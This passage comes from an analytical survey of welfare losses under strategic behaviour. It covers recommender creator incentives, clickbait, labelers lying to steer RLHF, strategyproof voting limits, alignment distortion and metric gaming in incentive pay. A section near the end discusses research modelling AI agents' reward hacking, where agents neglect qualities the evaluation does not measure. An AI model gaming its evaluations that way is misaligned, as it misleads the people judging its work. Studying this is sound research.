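r_i(σ_i − σ_{i+1}) + r_{i+1}(σ_{i+1} − σ_{i+2}) + ... + r_n·σ_n.

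When only the top item counts, its creator earns the margin by which it beats the runner-up. When the top K items count equally, each of their creators earns the margin over item K + 1. In both cases, a creator earns little if the item that would replace theirs is almost as good for the user.

If the weights match users' actual attention, this sum, calculated from a ranked list, rewards the creator for exactly their marginal contribution to the user's utility. When an item disappears, each item below it moves up a place and recovers part of the lost utility, so the formula subtracts that part.

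Under this rule, a creator who changes what they make gains or loses exactly as much as welfare does, counting their own production costs. Any change that benefits the creator therefore raises welfare, so creators who keep making such changes settle at an equilibrium. The optimum is also always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. In the sports example, two or more sports creators would earn nothing from the fans, so all but one would leave for the niches. Yao and colleagues prove that every equilibrium under the rule is optimal in this family of games.

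They could not determine whether this holds more generally. The earlier two-task example shows that it does not, since rewarding participants by marginal contribution can leave them stuck at half of the possible welfare. Yao and colleagues cite research suggesting that creators who are slightly unsure of each other's circumstances would tend to reach the best equilibrium, but this prediction about behaviour doesn't change the worst case.

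Without monotonicity, better content can reduce total pay. Suppose only the top item counts, and one perfect sports video earns 1 from a fan. If a second creator adds another perfect sports video, the total from that fan falls to zero, so neither creator earns anything even though the fan watches one of the videos and is fully satisfied. A creator who copies a successful video can therefore reduce the original's earnings to zero. Creators might well regard that as unfair, even though the rule never pays a worse item more than a better one.

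The rule also requires the platform to know each item's relevance and how users divide their attention. If the platform doesn't know the attention weights, Yao and colleagues propose searching for good ones by simulating how creators would respond. They defer the problems of inaccurate relevance scores and a limited budget to later research.

In simulations of the reward rules, ten creators tried small random changes and kept those that did not lower their payoff. One set of simulations had 52 users in eight groups of one to 20 users. Another used films and ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset. Backward rewards produced higher welfare overall than exposure or engagement pay, even when the weights were deliberately set wrong. In the first set, most of the gain went to smaller groups, and the largest group stayed about as satisfied as before. The advantage shrank when some content cost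 creators more to make than other content, because the costs kept them close to what they already did.

### How creators respond in practice

Creators may not reach an equilibrium even when it is optimal. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, simulate five creators and five users, one of whom has tastes midway between those of the other four. In the only equilibrium, each user is served by a different creator. This is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. But when creators change their content only a little at a time, two of them stay with the central user and another stays between two other users, who are poorly served. The price of anarchy doesn't include this loss because it measures welfare only at equilibrium.

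Halving the reward for serving the central user was enough to make creators move away from that user. The general method repeatedly lowers the weight on users who are well served and raises it on those who are not. Like backward rewards, it gives smaller rewards where satisfaction is already high, but it needs only an estimate of how satisfied each group is. In a three-week experiment on a large short-video platform, the method produced statistically significant gains in engagement and content diversity. Topics that the platform showed more often tended to attract more new videos, although the correlation was only 0.2.

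Other platform evidence suggests that models with a fixed number of items miss how recommendations affect the amount creators produce. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, cite one study in which creators who received extra exposure made more videos of similar quality, and a field experiment in which recommending popular items raised viewing but could reduce production. In their model, creators choose how much to post, and more accurate matching makes users happier with what they see but lowers total output, apparently because a creator who already gets nearly all the views in a niche gains little by posting more.

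Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, drop the assumption that the platform knows users' tastes. Instead, the platform estimates tastes from noisy ratings and chooses how strongly to smooth the estimates. Smoothing reduces the effect of noise but introduces a systematic error. They find that the platform should smooth less when creators respond to its estimates than when content is fixed, and simulations with film ratings and Amazon reviews support this finding. The reason is probably that, with fixed content, an error does harm only if it changes the ranking, whereas creators who adapt will move their content towards the mistaken estimate.

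The other extension concerns newcomers, whom platforms tend to reward with exposure. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models the quality of a newcomer's content, which rises with early exposure, the creator's share of revenue, and a bonus for producing a hit. If early exposure is scarce and the bar for further promotion is far too low or too high, extra quality hardly changes a newcomer's prospects. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, prove that charging an entry fee and adding the money to the reward pool can also raise quality.

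All these models, and the three-week experiment, assume that creators earn more by satisfying users. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) likewise uses engagement as a proxy for users' welfare. If creators can raise engagement by annoying or misleading people, engagement may rise while welfare falls.

### Quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model that possibility. Each creator makes one item and chooses its quality q and its amount of clickbait g, which stands for any trick that attracts engagement but makes the item worse for users. In their main example:

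- The item's engagement score is q + g.
- A user's utility is α + q − g/t, where α is the value of an item with neither quality nor clickbait, and t is the user's tolerance for clickbait.
- The creator's cost is q + pg, where p is the price of clickbait and is below 1, the price of quality.

The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement score among those that give the user at least zero utility. The creator of that item earns 1, and all creators bear their own costs.

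Suppose there are two creators and α and t are both 1. Competition for the reward raises the creators' spending until their expected profits are zero. Each then spends a random amount between 0 and 1, and the higher spender, who wins, spends 2/3 on average. Since clickbait is the cheaper way to raise engagement, each creator uses as much as the user will tolerate. The first unit of clickbait requires no quality, because an item with g = 1 and q = 0 still gives the user zero utility. Each extra unit must be matched with a unit of quality.

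The table gives the average outcome for the item the user sees, calculated from this equilibrium. The last two rows are for platforms that rank by quality alone or recommend at random.

| Platform's rule | Quality | Clickbait | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, p = 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Engagement, p = 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| Engagement, p = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
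| Random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that in this example, if all users have the same tolerance, quality always falls as the price of clickbait, p, rises. Creators can put everything they spend into quality when clickbait is free, but once it has a price they spend money on it first and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that a platform could raise quality by making its metric easier to game, for instance by publishing its ranking algorithm so that creators needn't work it out.

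The last column gives a reason not to follow that advice. As p rises from 0 to 0.9, quality almost disappears, but the user's utility rises from 0 to 0.27 because clickbait falls by more than quality does. For p below 1, the user's average utility is p²/3. An operator who judged reforms by the quality of what people watch would choose p = 0, which is the worst price for users.

If creators could not use clickbait, the engagement metric would lead to the same outcome as ranking by quality alone. With that outcome as the aligned benchmark and users' utility as the measure of welfare, the Price of Gaming is 100 per cent at p = 0, 95 per cent at p = 0.5 and 84 per cent at p = 0.9.

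Users also do better under random recommendation. A creator's chance of being shown then doesn't depend on the item's engagement, so creators put in no effort and users get the baseline value of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that optimising engagement is worse for users than random recommendation whenever α is positive and all users have the same tolerance. If α is zero or negative, users get zero utility either way, because under random recommendation creators supply only the minimum quality that users will accept, and under engagement ranking they use clickbait to cancel out whatever users would have gained.

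When users differ, optimising engagement can instead do better than random recommendation. Immorlica and colleagues construct such cases with two types of user, in a version of the model based on watch time. The two types must have fairly similar tolerances, presumably because a creator who wants to reach both has to satisfy the less tolerant users, which leaves the more tolerant ones with a surplus. When the tolerances are far apart, creators can target one type at a time, and random recommendation can again be better.

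Differences between users can also cancel the quality gain from free clickbait. With N sufficiently distinct types, each creator competes for only a small part of the audience and so invests little. Average quality can be as low as 1/N even at p = 0, compared with 2/3 when the platform ranks by quality. With enough types, ranking by engagement can produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. A platform whose only goal is engagement might therefore do better to reward quality, if it could measure quality.

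The model assumes that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it, so their utility never falls below zero. This assumption favors engagement ranking, because people who discover that a headline was misleading only after clicking on it could have negative utility.

The model predicts that clickbait and quality will rise together, because clickbait has to come with enough quality to keep users. Immorlica and colleagues tested this against a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated posts from their own feeds. As proxies, they used the author's apparent anger for clickbait and the number of favourites for quality. The rank correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological feed. For non-political posts in the chronological feed, it was close to zero. Favourites are a form of engagement, so angry posts may attract more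 of them whatever their quality.

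## The welfare cost of making manipulation unprofitable

Creators adapt what they make to what a platform rewards, while labelers may give false answers to influence how the finished model behaves. A designer can try to catch and punish these labelers, as with the audits proposed for federated learning, or change how the system combines answers so that lying never helps them. Changing how answers are combined can lower welfare, sometimes by more than the lying would have.

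Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices between pairs of responses into an estimated reward for each response, and then trains the model to favour high-reward responses.

Kleine Buening and colleagues model k labelers who may lie. Each labeler values a response by a weighted sum of its features, using their own weights, and welfare is the average of these values across labelers. A labeler lies by answering as though they had different weights. The ratios below are again optimal welfare divided by actual welfare, the inverse of the paper's "approximation ratio".

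### Lying, and preventing lies

In one of their examples, labeler 1 cares only about detail and labeler 2 only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A has 0.5 of each quality, and response B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The system adds up the labelers' estimated weights and picks the response that scores higher under the summed weights, which is A if both labelers are honest. But labeler 1 can answer as though they disliked warmth as much as they like detail. The two weights on warmth then cancel out, and the system picks B.

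Labeler 2 can retaliate. If both labelers push as hard as the system's limit on weights allows, their efforts cancel out and leave a tie, which the system might break with a coin toss. Neither gains by pushing less, so this is an equilibrium. A designer could instead pick a labeler at random and use that labeler's favourite response. This rule is strategyproof, meaning that truthful reporting is always a best choice.

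| | Response | Value to labeler 1 | Value to labeler 2 | Welfare | Optimum ÷ welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only labeler 1 lies | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| Both lie as much as they can | A or B, by coin toss | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 1.14 |
| A random labeler decides | A or B, equally likely | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 1.14 |

The random rule produces an eighth less welfare than the original rule would if labelers answered honestly, but no less than the original rule would produce given how they would actually answer. A designer who expects labelers to lie should use the second comparison.

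A single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten labelers have a weight of 1 on feature X, and an eleventh has a weight of 1 on feature Y. Response A has almost 1 unit of X. Response B has 0.01 units of Y and almost 1 unit of Z, which nobody cares about. If the system accepts weights of up to 10, the eleventh labeler can claim a weight of 10 on Z and 0 on everything else. The system then picks B as long as B has slightly more Z than A has X. Total value falls from about 10 to 0.01, a ratio of about 1,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the amount of Y in B shrinks toward zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example like this to prove that one liar can make the result of Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing training method, almost arbitrarily bad.

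That ratio is not a price of anarchy, because the outcome is not an equilibrium. Any one of the ten could restore A by exaggerating their own weight on X. If all ten did so, the eleventh could not change the outcome, so the price of stability is 1. Bad equilibria exist, but they require the ten to act against their own interests. For example, if all eleven pretended to want Z, nobody could change the result alone.

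### Why strategyproof rules can lose so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method keeps at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. With ten labelers, that is a loss of 90 per cent. The proof turns training into an election:

1. Take one prompt and several possible responses, each with a feature of its own. Labelers can then rank the responses in any order, as voters rank candidates. Let each labeler's favourite be worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less than 1, and the rest almost nothing.
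2. A strategyproof training method picks a response based on these rankings, so it is also a strategyproof voting rule.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that leaves nothing to chance and can elect at least three candidates must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worth almost nothing to everyone else, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite has a total value of about 1, and the other response has a total of about k.

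A rule that can choose only between two fixed responses does even worse. If all the labelers agree that two other responses are the best, welfare is close to zero.

Randomizing the rule does not help. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof randomized rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever elect one of a fixed pair. Suppose k labelers each have a different favourite but share a second choice that they value almost as much. No dictator picks the shared second choice. If enough responses could be that second choice, there is at least one that the pair rules almost never pick. When that response is the shared second choice, the total welfare is about 1, whereas picking it would have given almost k.

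Letting a random labeler decide achieves exactly this limit, provided that no response has a negative value to anyone. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of getting their favourite, so the expected total value is at least 1/k of what it would be if everyone could have their favourite at once. No single response can be worth more than all those favourites combined, so the expected total is also at least 1/k of the best response's value.

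### What the 1/k limit depends on

The worst case occurs only when all the labelers share a second choice that they like almost as much as their own favourites. With ten labelers, if that second choice were worth only half as much as a favourite, the ratio would be 5 instead of 10.

The proof also requires at least three responses. If there are only two, and each labeler values one at 1 and the other at 0, a majority vote is both strategyproof and optimal.

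Payments are another way to discourage manipulation without losing welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude them because they are often impractical, but other researchers have designed payments that make honesty the best choice, often by charging labelers for the loss their answers cause to others. In the example with detail and warmth, labeler 1 gains 0.25 by getting B but would have to pay the 0.5 that labeler 2 loses. Labeler 1 would then do better to be honest, and the system would pick A.

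*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that makes many decisions, each between two options. It proves that settling each decision by its own vote is strategyproof if people's utilities are linear in the features and extra support never hurts an option. A vote records only which option somebody prefers, so people cannot exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Two such rules are majority voting and letting a random person settle each decision.

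They also prove that ordinary RLHF becomes a rule of this kind if it pools everybody's labels, the labelers always choose the option they prefer, and the finished model faces the same mix of decisions as in training. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, who found manipulation in methods that estimate how strongly each labeler feels. But if honest answers are noisy, a labeler can gain by choosing their preferred option more consistently than an honest person would.

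A chatbot also chooses among far more than two responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that in this case idealised RLHF ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random rival. Voters can manipulate Borda voting by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last, which lowers the rival's score.

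Welfare can fall below 1/k of the optimum if some people are harmed. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure utility relative to a coin toss between the two options, so it can be negative. Suppose nine people each gain 1 from option A and lose 1 from option B, while a tenth loses 20 from A and gains 20 from B. Option B is better, with a total of 11. A randomly chosen person picks A nine times out of ten, for an expected total of −8.8, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from random choice has no limit in their model.

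The rules lost much less welfare on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In these four datasets, letting a random person decide lost only a limited share of the possible welfare, because majorities with mild preferences did not generally face minorities with intense opposing ones.

### Replacing the average with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the 1/k limit by narrowing the problem. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, estimates each labeler's weights and a range of plausible values around them. It takes the median weight on each feature across labelers and trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable plausible medians.

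Suppose five labelers have weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3 on a feature. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the labeler at −2 claims to be at −20, the average falls to −3 but the median stays at 1. That labeler could change the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would move it the wrong way. (With an even number of labelers, the system must use one of the two middle values, because exaggeration can shift their average.)

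The method also assumes that the model can set each feature anywhere in its range regardless of the others, so the possible combinations of features form a box, or hyperrectangle. The best model sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative. With perfect data and an odd number of labelers, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

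The assumption excludes the elections used to prove the 1/k limit, in which making one response more likely makes the others less likely. It also excludes many ordinary trade-offs, such as the one between detail and brevity.

Because the labels are noisy, the method is only approximately strategyproof. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves this bound. The factor κ is larger if a labeler's comparisons give little information about some of the models that could result. It accounts for all of these models, not only the best one, because a lie might lead to any of them.

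The limit on the welfare loss is the sum of two terms, and it applies whether labelers are honest or follow some other strategy that is best whatever the others do:

- **√(d/k)** covers the difference between the median and the mean.
- **k√(d/n)**, multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model, covers estimation error. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep this term constant, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

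Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the model approaches the optimum as labelers and comparisons increase, but their proof treats the median weight as approaching the mean, which need not happen when preferences are skewed. Suppose 60 per cent of labelers have a weight of 1 on a feature and 40 per cent have a weight of −3. The median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, however many labelers there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the method sets it to 1 even when all labelers are truthful, and welfare is −0.6. Setting it to −1 would give 0.6. The median resists exaggeration because it is largely unaffected by how strongly people feel, but welfare depends on that strength.

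### Distortion

Even a method designed to maximise welfare can lose some of it when everyone is honest, because a comparison shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility of a model trained on honest comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) derives bounds on it.

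In their model, a response's utility to a user is between 0 and 1, and the user prefers x to y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). A higher β means that users choose the better response more reliably. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses, however many users take part.

Suppose β is about 4.6, so that a user prefers a worthless response to a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. One response, S, has a utility of 1 for 2.3 per cent of users and 0 for the rest. Every other response has a utility of 0 for that small group and 0.01 for the rest. The small group nearly always chooses S, while the rest choose against it about 51 per cent of the time, just enough to make every comparison even overall. No one can therefore tell from the data which response is S, even though its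 average utility is 0.023, about 2.34 times the others' average of 0.0098.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) matches this limit. Without estimating rewards, it searches for a model whose responses people would, on average, prefer at least half the time to those of any other model. Those other models include the one with the highest welfare, so its welfare can exceed the NLHF model's by only a limited amount.

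| β | Chance of preferring a worthless response to a perfect one | Distortion of NLHF | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The upper bounds on RLHF's distortion may be loose. For large β, Gölz and colleagues prove only that this distortion is at least about β, which is roughly twice NLHF's distortion.

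These figures assume that training can change the model without restriction. In practice, developers keep the trained model close to the original. NLHF keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model within the allowed distance, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β if most comparisons involve a response that the trained model is hardly allowed to give. RLHF then judges the remaining responses mainly by how often they beat that one, and may favour a response that is much less useful on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues re-examine the exponential result for a version of RLHF that clips rewards, focusing on this mismatch between the training data and the original model. Their subtitle calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

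Asking people for more information can reduce distortion. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per person are enough, under certain conditions, to infer the population's mix of preferences. But the training method has to use the fact that the answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound on distortion still applies to RLHF and NLHF when each user makes several comparisons.

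Another remedy is to give different groups different responses. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove that one model can achieve the NLHF guarantee for many overlapping groups at once. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. Distortion can fall below 1 because the benchmark is the best policy that treats everybody alike. If half of users want one response and half want another, such a policy gives an average utility of 0.5, but a model that can tell the groups apart gives 1.

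Most of this research assumes honest answers. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) studies utilities that are linear in d features. It finds that when a randomized rule knows each candidate's features, the lowest worst-case distortion it can achieve grows in proportion to √d. The paper leaves the question of how well such rules withstand strategic voters to future research.

### Comparing the three losses

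| | Lying | A strategyproof rule | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour varies | Labelers start to lie, and the rule stays the same | The designer changes the rule, and labelers are honest | Nobody's; labelers are honest throughout |
| Benchmark | Best model for the labelers' true preferences | Best model for the labelers' true preferences | Best model for users' true preferences, within the allowed distance from the original |
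| Worst-case ratio | Unlimited for Pessimistic Social Welfare | At least k | 2.34 for NLHF at β = 4.6 |
| What the designer can do | Remove it with a strategyproof rule | Avoid it with suitable payments, or reduce it where features or decisions can be settled separately | Reduce it with NLHF, more information from each person, or different responses for different groups |

A designer may not be able to remove all three losses at once. Asking people how strongly they feel would reduce distortion, but it would also let them exaggerate.

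## Paying by score

Strategyproof rules prevent gaming by limiting how much any participant's answers can change the outcome. A server that pays clients for work can't do this, because a client whose pay doesn't depend on its score may have no reason to work. The server can still choose the reward rule, the function that turns a score into a payment. But if gaming also raises the score, a rule that gets clients to work usually gets them to game too.

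### The limit for a single score

In the two-effort example, a client who does real work a and gaming g gets a score of a + kg, at a cost of (a² + g²)/2. Every mixture of work and gaming that reaches a given score earns the same pay, so the client picks the one with the lowest cost. One more point costs a through work and g/k through gaming. These are equal at the lowest-cost mixture, so g = ka.

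The reward rule therefore affects only which score the client aims for. At a score of m, real work is m/(1 + k²) and welfare is (m − m²/2)/(1 + k²). Welfare is highest at m = 1, where it equals 1/(2(1 + k²)). The optimum is 1/2, so the ratio of optimal to actual welfare is at least 1 + k². At k = 0.5 the ratio is at least 1.25, which means a loss of at least 20 per cent. This limit applies to any rule that uses only the score, including linear pay, thresholds and caps.

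The best linear rate, 1/(1 + k²), reaches the limit. At k = 0.5 the rate is 0.8, which produces 0.8 of real work, a score of 1 and welfare of 0.40. A single bonus for reaching a score of 1 has the same effect if it is larger than the client's cost of 0.4. The two rules differ in who gets the surplus. At a rate of 0.8 the client earns 0.8, the full value of its real work, so the server gets nothing. A bonus of 0.5 leaves 0.1 for the client and 0.3 for the server. With linear pay, the server could also get 0.3 by charging a joining fee.

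*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) gives the general formula for linear pay. The formula uses two vectors, one for how much each activity adds to value and one for how much each adds to the metric. If the activities have separate costs of the kind used above, the best linear rate keeps a share of the possible welfare equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the vectors. In the example, the vectors are (1, 0) and (1, k), so the share is 1/(1 + k²).

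The formula changes if doing one activity makes the other easier or harder. In one of Budde's examples, where k is 1 and each activity makes the other easier, the ratio is 4/3 instead of 2. A little of the second activity is then useful because it makes the real work easier.

Noise also lowers the best rate. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a metric by its distortion and its risk, and Budde's formula combines the two. If the score has random noise with variance σ² and the client's aversion to risk is ρ, the best rate is 1/(1 + k² + ρσ²). If the client's dislike of risk counts as a cost, the ratio becomes 1 + k² + ρσ². Gaming and noise thus enter the formula in the same way. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, had already pointed out that wasteful manipulation of a metric can justify the same incentives as noise.

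### Audits and additional metrics

The server can get below 1 + k² only by changing what it measures. A better metric lowers k, and halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the limit from 1.25 to about 1.06. An audit makes pay depend on something besides the score. The table shows the best linear rate at k = 0.5 for different expected fines per unit of gaming, excluding audit costs.

| Expected fine | Best rate | Real work | Gaming | Score | Welfare | Ratio |
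|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.400 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.475 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |

Audits also let the server pay more per point, because less of the extra effort goes into gaming. The score is 1 in every row, so it doesn't show the benefit of the audits.

A second metric can help even if clients can game it as easily as the first. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student with a fixed number of hours and a grade that combines a test with homework. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counted, the student would cheat. But matching what an hour of study adds to both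 marks takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. If each point is worth the same however many the student already has, study is the best use of every hour when the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade.

If cheating and copying each earned 5 points an hour, 0.8 hours split between them would earn the same marks as an hour of study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no monotone grading rule (one where higher marks never lower the grade) could then get the student to study at all. They also prove that a linear rule can induce any pattern of effort that some monotone rule can. A teacher therefore gains nothing from a more complicated monotone formula, but needs to know how quickly each kind of effort raises each mark.

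In their model the student stops gaming completely, because every hour is equally burdensome and all of them go to the best activity. In the two-effort example the client always does some gaming, because the first bit is almost no burden. A second metric still helps. Suppose real work raises both metrics equally, a separate trick raises each one, and the server splits the rate evenly between them. Real work earns the full rate, but each trick earns half as much as before. The best ratio falls from 1 + k² to 1 + k²/2, which is 1.125 at k = 0.5. With n such metrics it is 1 + k²/n. The gain disappears if one trick raises all the metrics, as it might if the server used several similar test sets.

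*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this kind of model to a wider family of costs. It also allows for people who don't fully understand the classifier or how their actions affect it, and who want to pass it but don't care about scoring any higher.

### Valuable work that no score measures

A client may also neglect useful work because the metric leaves it out. Holmstrom and Milgrom study a worker who divides attention between a measured and an unmeasured task. Up to a point, the worker will work without extra pay and divide the time as the employer asks. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better than any linear payment for the measured one, even when the worker doesn't mind risk.

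Suppose a hospital would willingly spend ten hours on a shared model, five on common illnesses and five on rare ones, but the test covers only the common ones. Any payment per point gives the hospital a reason to spend all ten hours on common illnesses. If doctors can't use the model unless it handles rare illnesses too, the payment makes the model worthless. A fixed wage works only because the hospital was willing to contribute anyway. The client in the two-effort example isn't, so it would do nothing for a fixed wage.

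When two tasks are equally valuable and the measured one only partly displaces the unmeasured one, the best pay rate lies between zero and the measured task's full value. Suppose each task is worth 1 per unit of effort, and each extra unit on the measured task displaces half a unit on the other. Without noise, the best rate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the displaced work is worth more than the work that replaces it, the best rate is negative.

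Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing up jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones. A server could similarly pay some clients by score for common illnesses and pay others a fixed amount to work on rare ones. As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains whose franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay. In their theory, the difference arises because franchisees have a stake in the long-term value of the business. The pattern fits the theory, but franchisees and managers may differ in other ways.

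*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies multitask theory to AI agents. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent weights each quality by a mix of the designer's true priorities and the evaluation's rewards. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into unmeasured qualities than it should, and normally puts in less.

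They also propose predicting which qualities will get too much effort with an index, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the designer's. A measured quality with an index above 1 can still get too little effort, although they state that it always gets too much. Suppose the designer gives three qualities a weight of 1 each, the agent's weights on them are 3, 1.2 and 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then spends 84, 13 and 2 per cent of its effort on them. The second quality has an index of 1.2 but gets 13 per cent instead of the ideal 33, because the first draws effort away from it. A designer should therefore compare the indices with each other rather than with 1.

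Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one quality to check, ten tools create 55 qualities and a hundred create 5,050. Evaluators who check two qualities per tool would cover 36 per cent of them with ten tools and 4 per cent with a hundred. This drop in coverage doesn't prove that the loss grows as fast as they suggest, since many of the unchecked qualities may matter little.

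### A rate per point or a bonus

Linear pay and a threshold bonus did equally well in the two-effort example because the server knew the client's costs exactly. Their results differ when clients have different abilities. Suppose three clients have abilities of 0.5, 1 and 2, and a client with twice the ability bears half the cost for the same effort. As before, k is 0.5.

| Ability | Best possible welfare | Welfare at a rate of 0.8 | Welfare with a bonus of 0.5 for a score of 1 |
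|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

The weakest client would have to spend 0.8 to earn the 0.5 bonus, so it does nothing. The strongest stops at a score of 1, although further work would be worth more than it costs. The ratio for the whole group is 1.25 with linear pay and 1.75 with the bonus. A server could correct the bonus scheme by giving each client its own target, but this would require knowing each client's ability.

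If clients don't mind risk, noise in the score that averages zero has no effect under linear pay, but with a bonus it changes how much an extra point improves the chance of success. Suppose the noise is equally likely to take any value from −0.5 to 0.5. A client of ability 1 would then stop trying for the 0.5 bonus, because a true score of 1 would win it only half the time. A bonus of 0.8 for a measured score of 0.9 would bring the client back to a true score of 1 and welfare of 0.40. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, on a study of executive bonuses, likewise reports that performance targets can be fully efficient when managers are indifferent to risk. But the server has to adjust the target and the bonus to the amount of noise.

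Holmstrom and Milgrom give another reason for linear pay, which applies when people can watch their results build up and adjust as they go. Under certain assumptions about noise and attitudes to risk, the best contract is linear in the final result and leads to steady effort throughout. With a threshold, a client could stop working once it had secured its bonus or fallen too far behind to reach it. This seems relevant to federated learning, where training takes many rounds and clients may see their scores along the way.

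But linear pay isn't always best. *On the Design and Performance of Piece-Rate Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2009) compares it with the best possible contract for a risk-averse worker with limited wealth. Linear pay can do well when effort has only a modest effect on output, but relatively poorly when the effect is large. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies managers who choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. Under general conditions, the best contract in its model is a fixed bonus for a return above a threshold.

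### Sharing the reward for a task

When several clients can do the same task, a client's pay may also depend on how many others do it. Suppose ten clients can each do either a shared task worth 1 or a private task worth 0.1, and extra clients add nothing to the shared task. The total value is highest, at 1.9, when one client does the shared task and the other nine do their private ones.

If the server splits the value of the shared task equally, each of the ten clients on it earns 0.1 and none gains by leaving. This equilibrium is worth 1, so the ratio is 1.9. If the server instead pays each client its marginal contribution, clients on a crowded task earn nothing, so all but one leave and the resulting equilibrium is optimal.

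Paying clients by marginal contribution can still leave them stuck, however. In the earlier two-task example, client 1 does task A, the only task open to client 2. If clients on the same task split its value equally, client 2 joins A for half its value, and client 1 then does better by moving to B. Paying for duplicated work can thus raise welfare by pushing a more flexible client to another task.

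Chandan and colleagues provide a way to find the rule with the lowest worst-case ratio. Let W(k) be the value of a task when k clients do it, and F(k) the pay of each of them. Suppose x clients do the task in equilibrium, y clients do it in the optimum, and z clients do it in both. A rule guarantees a ratio of at most ρ if every such combination satisfies

W(y) − ρ·W(x) + (x − z)·F(x) − (y − z)·F(x + 1) ≤ 0.

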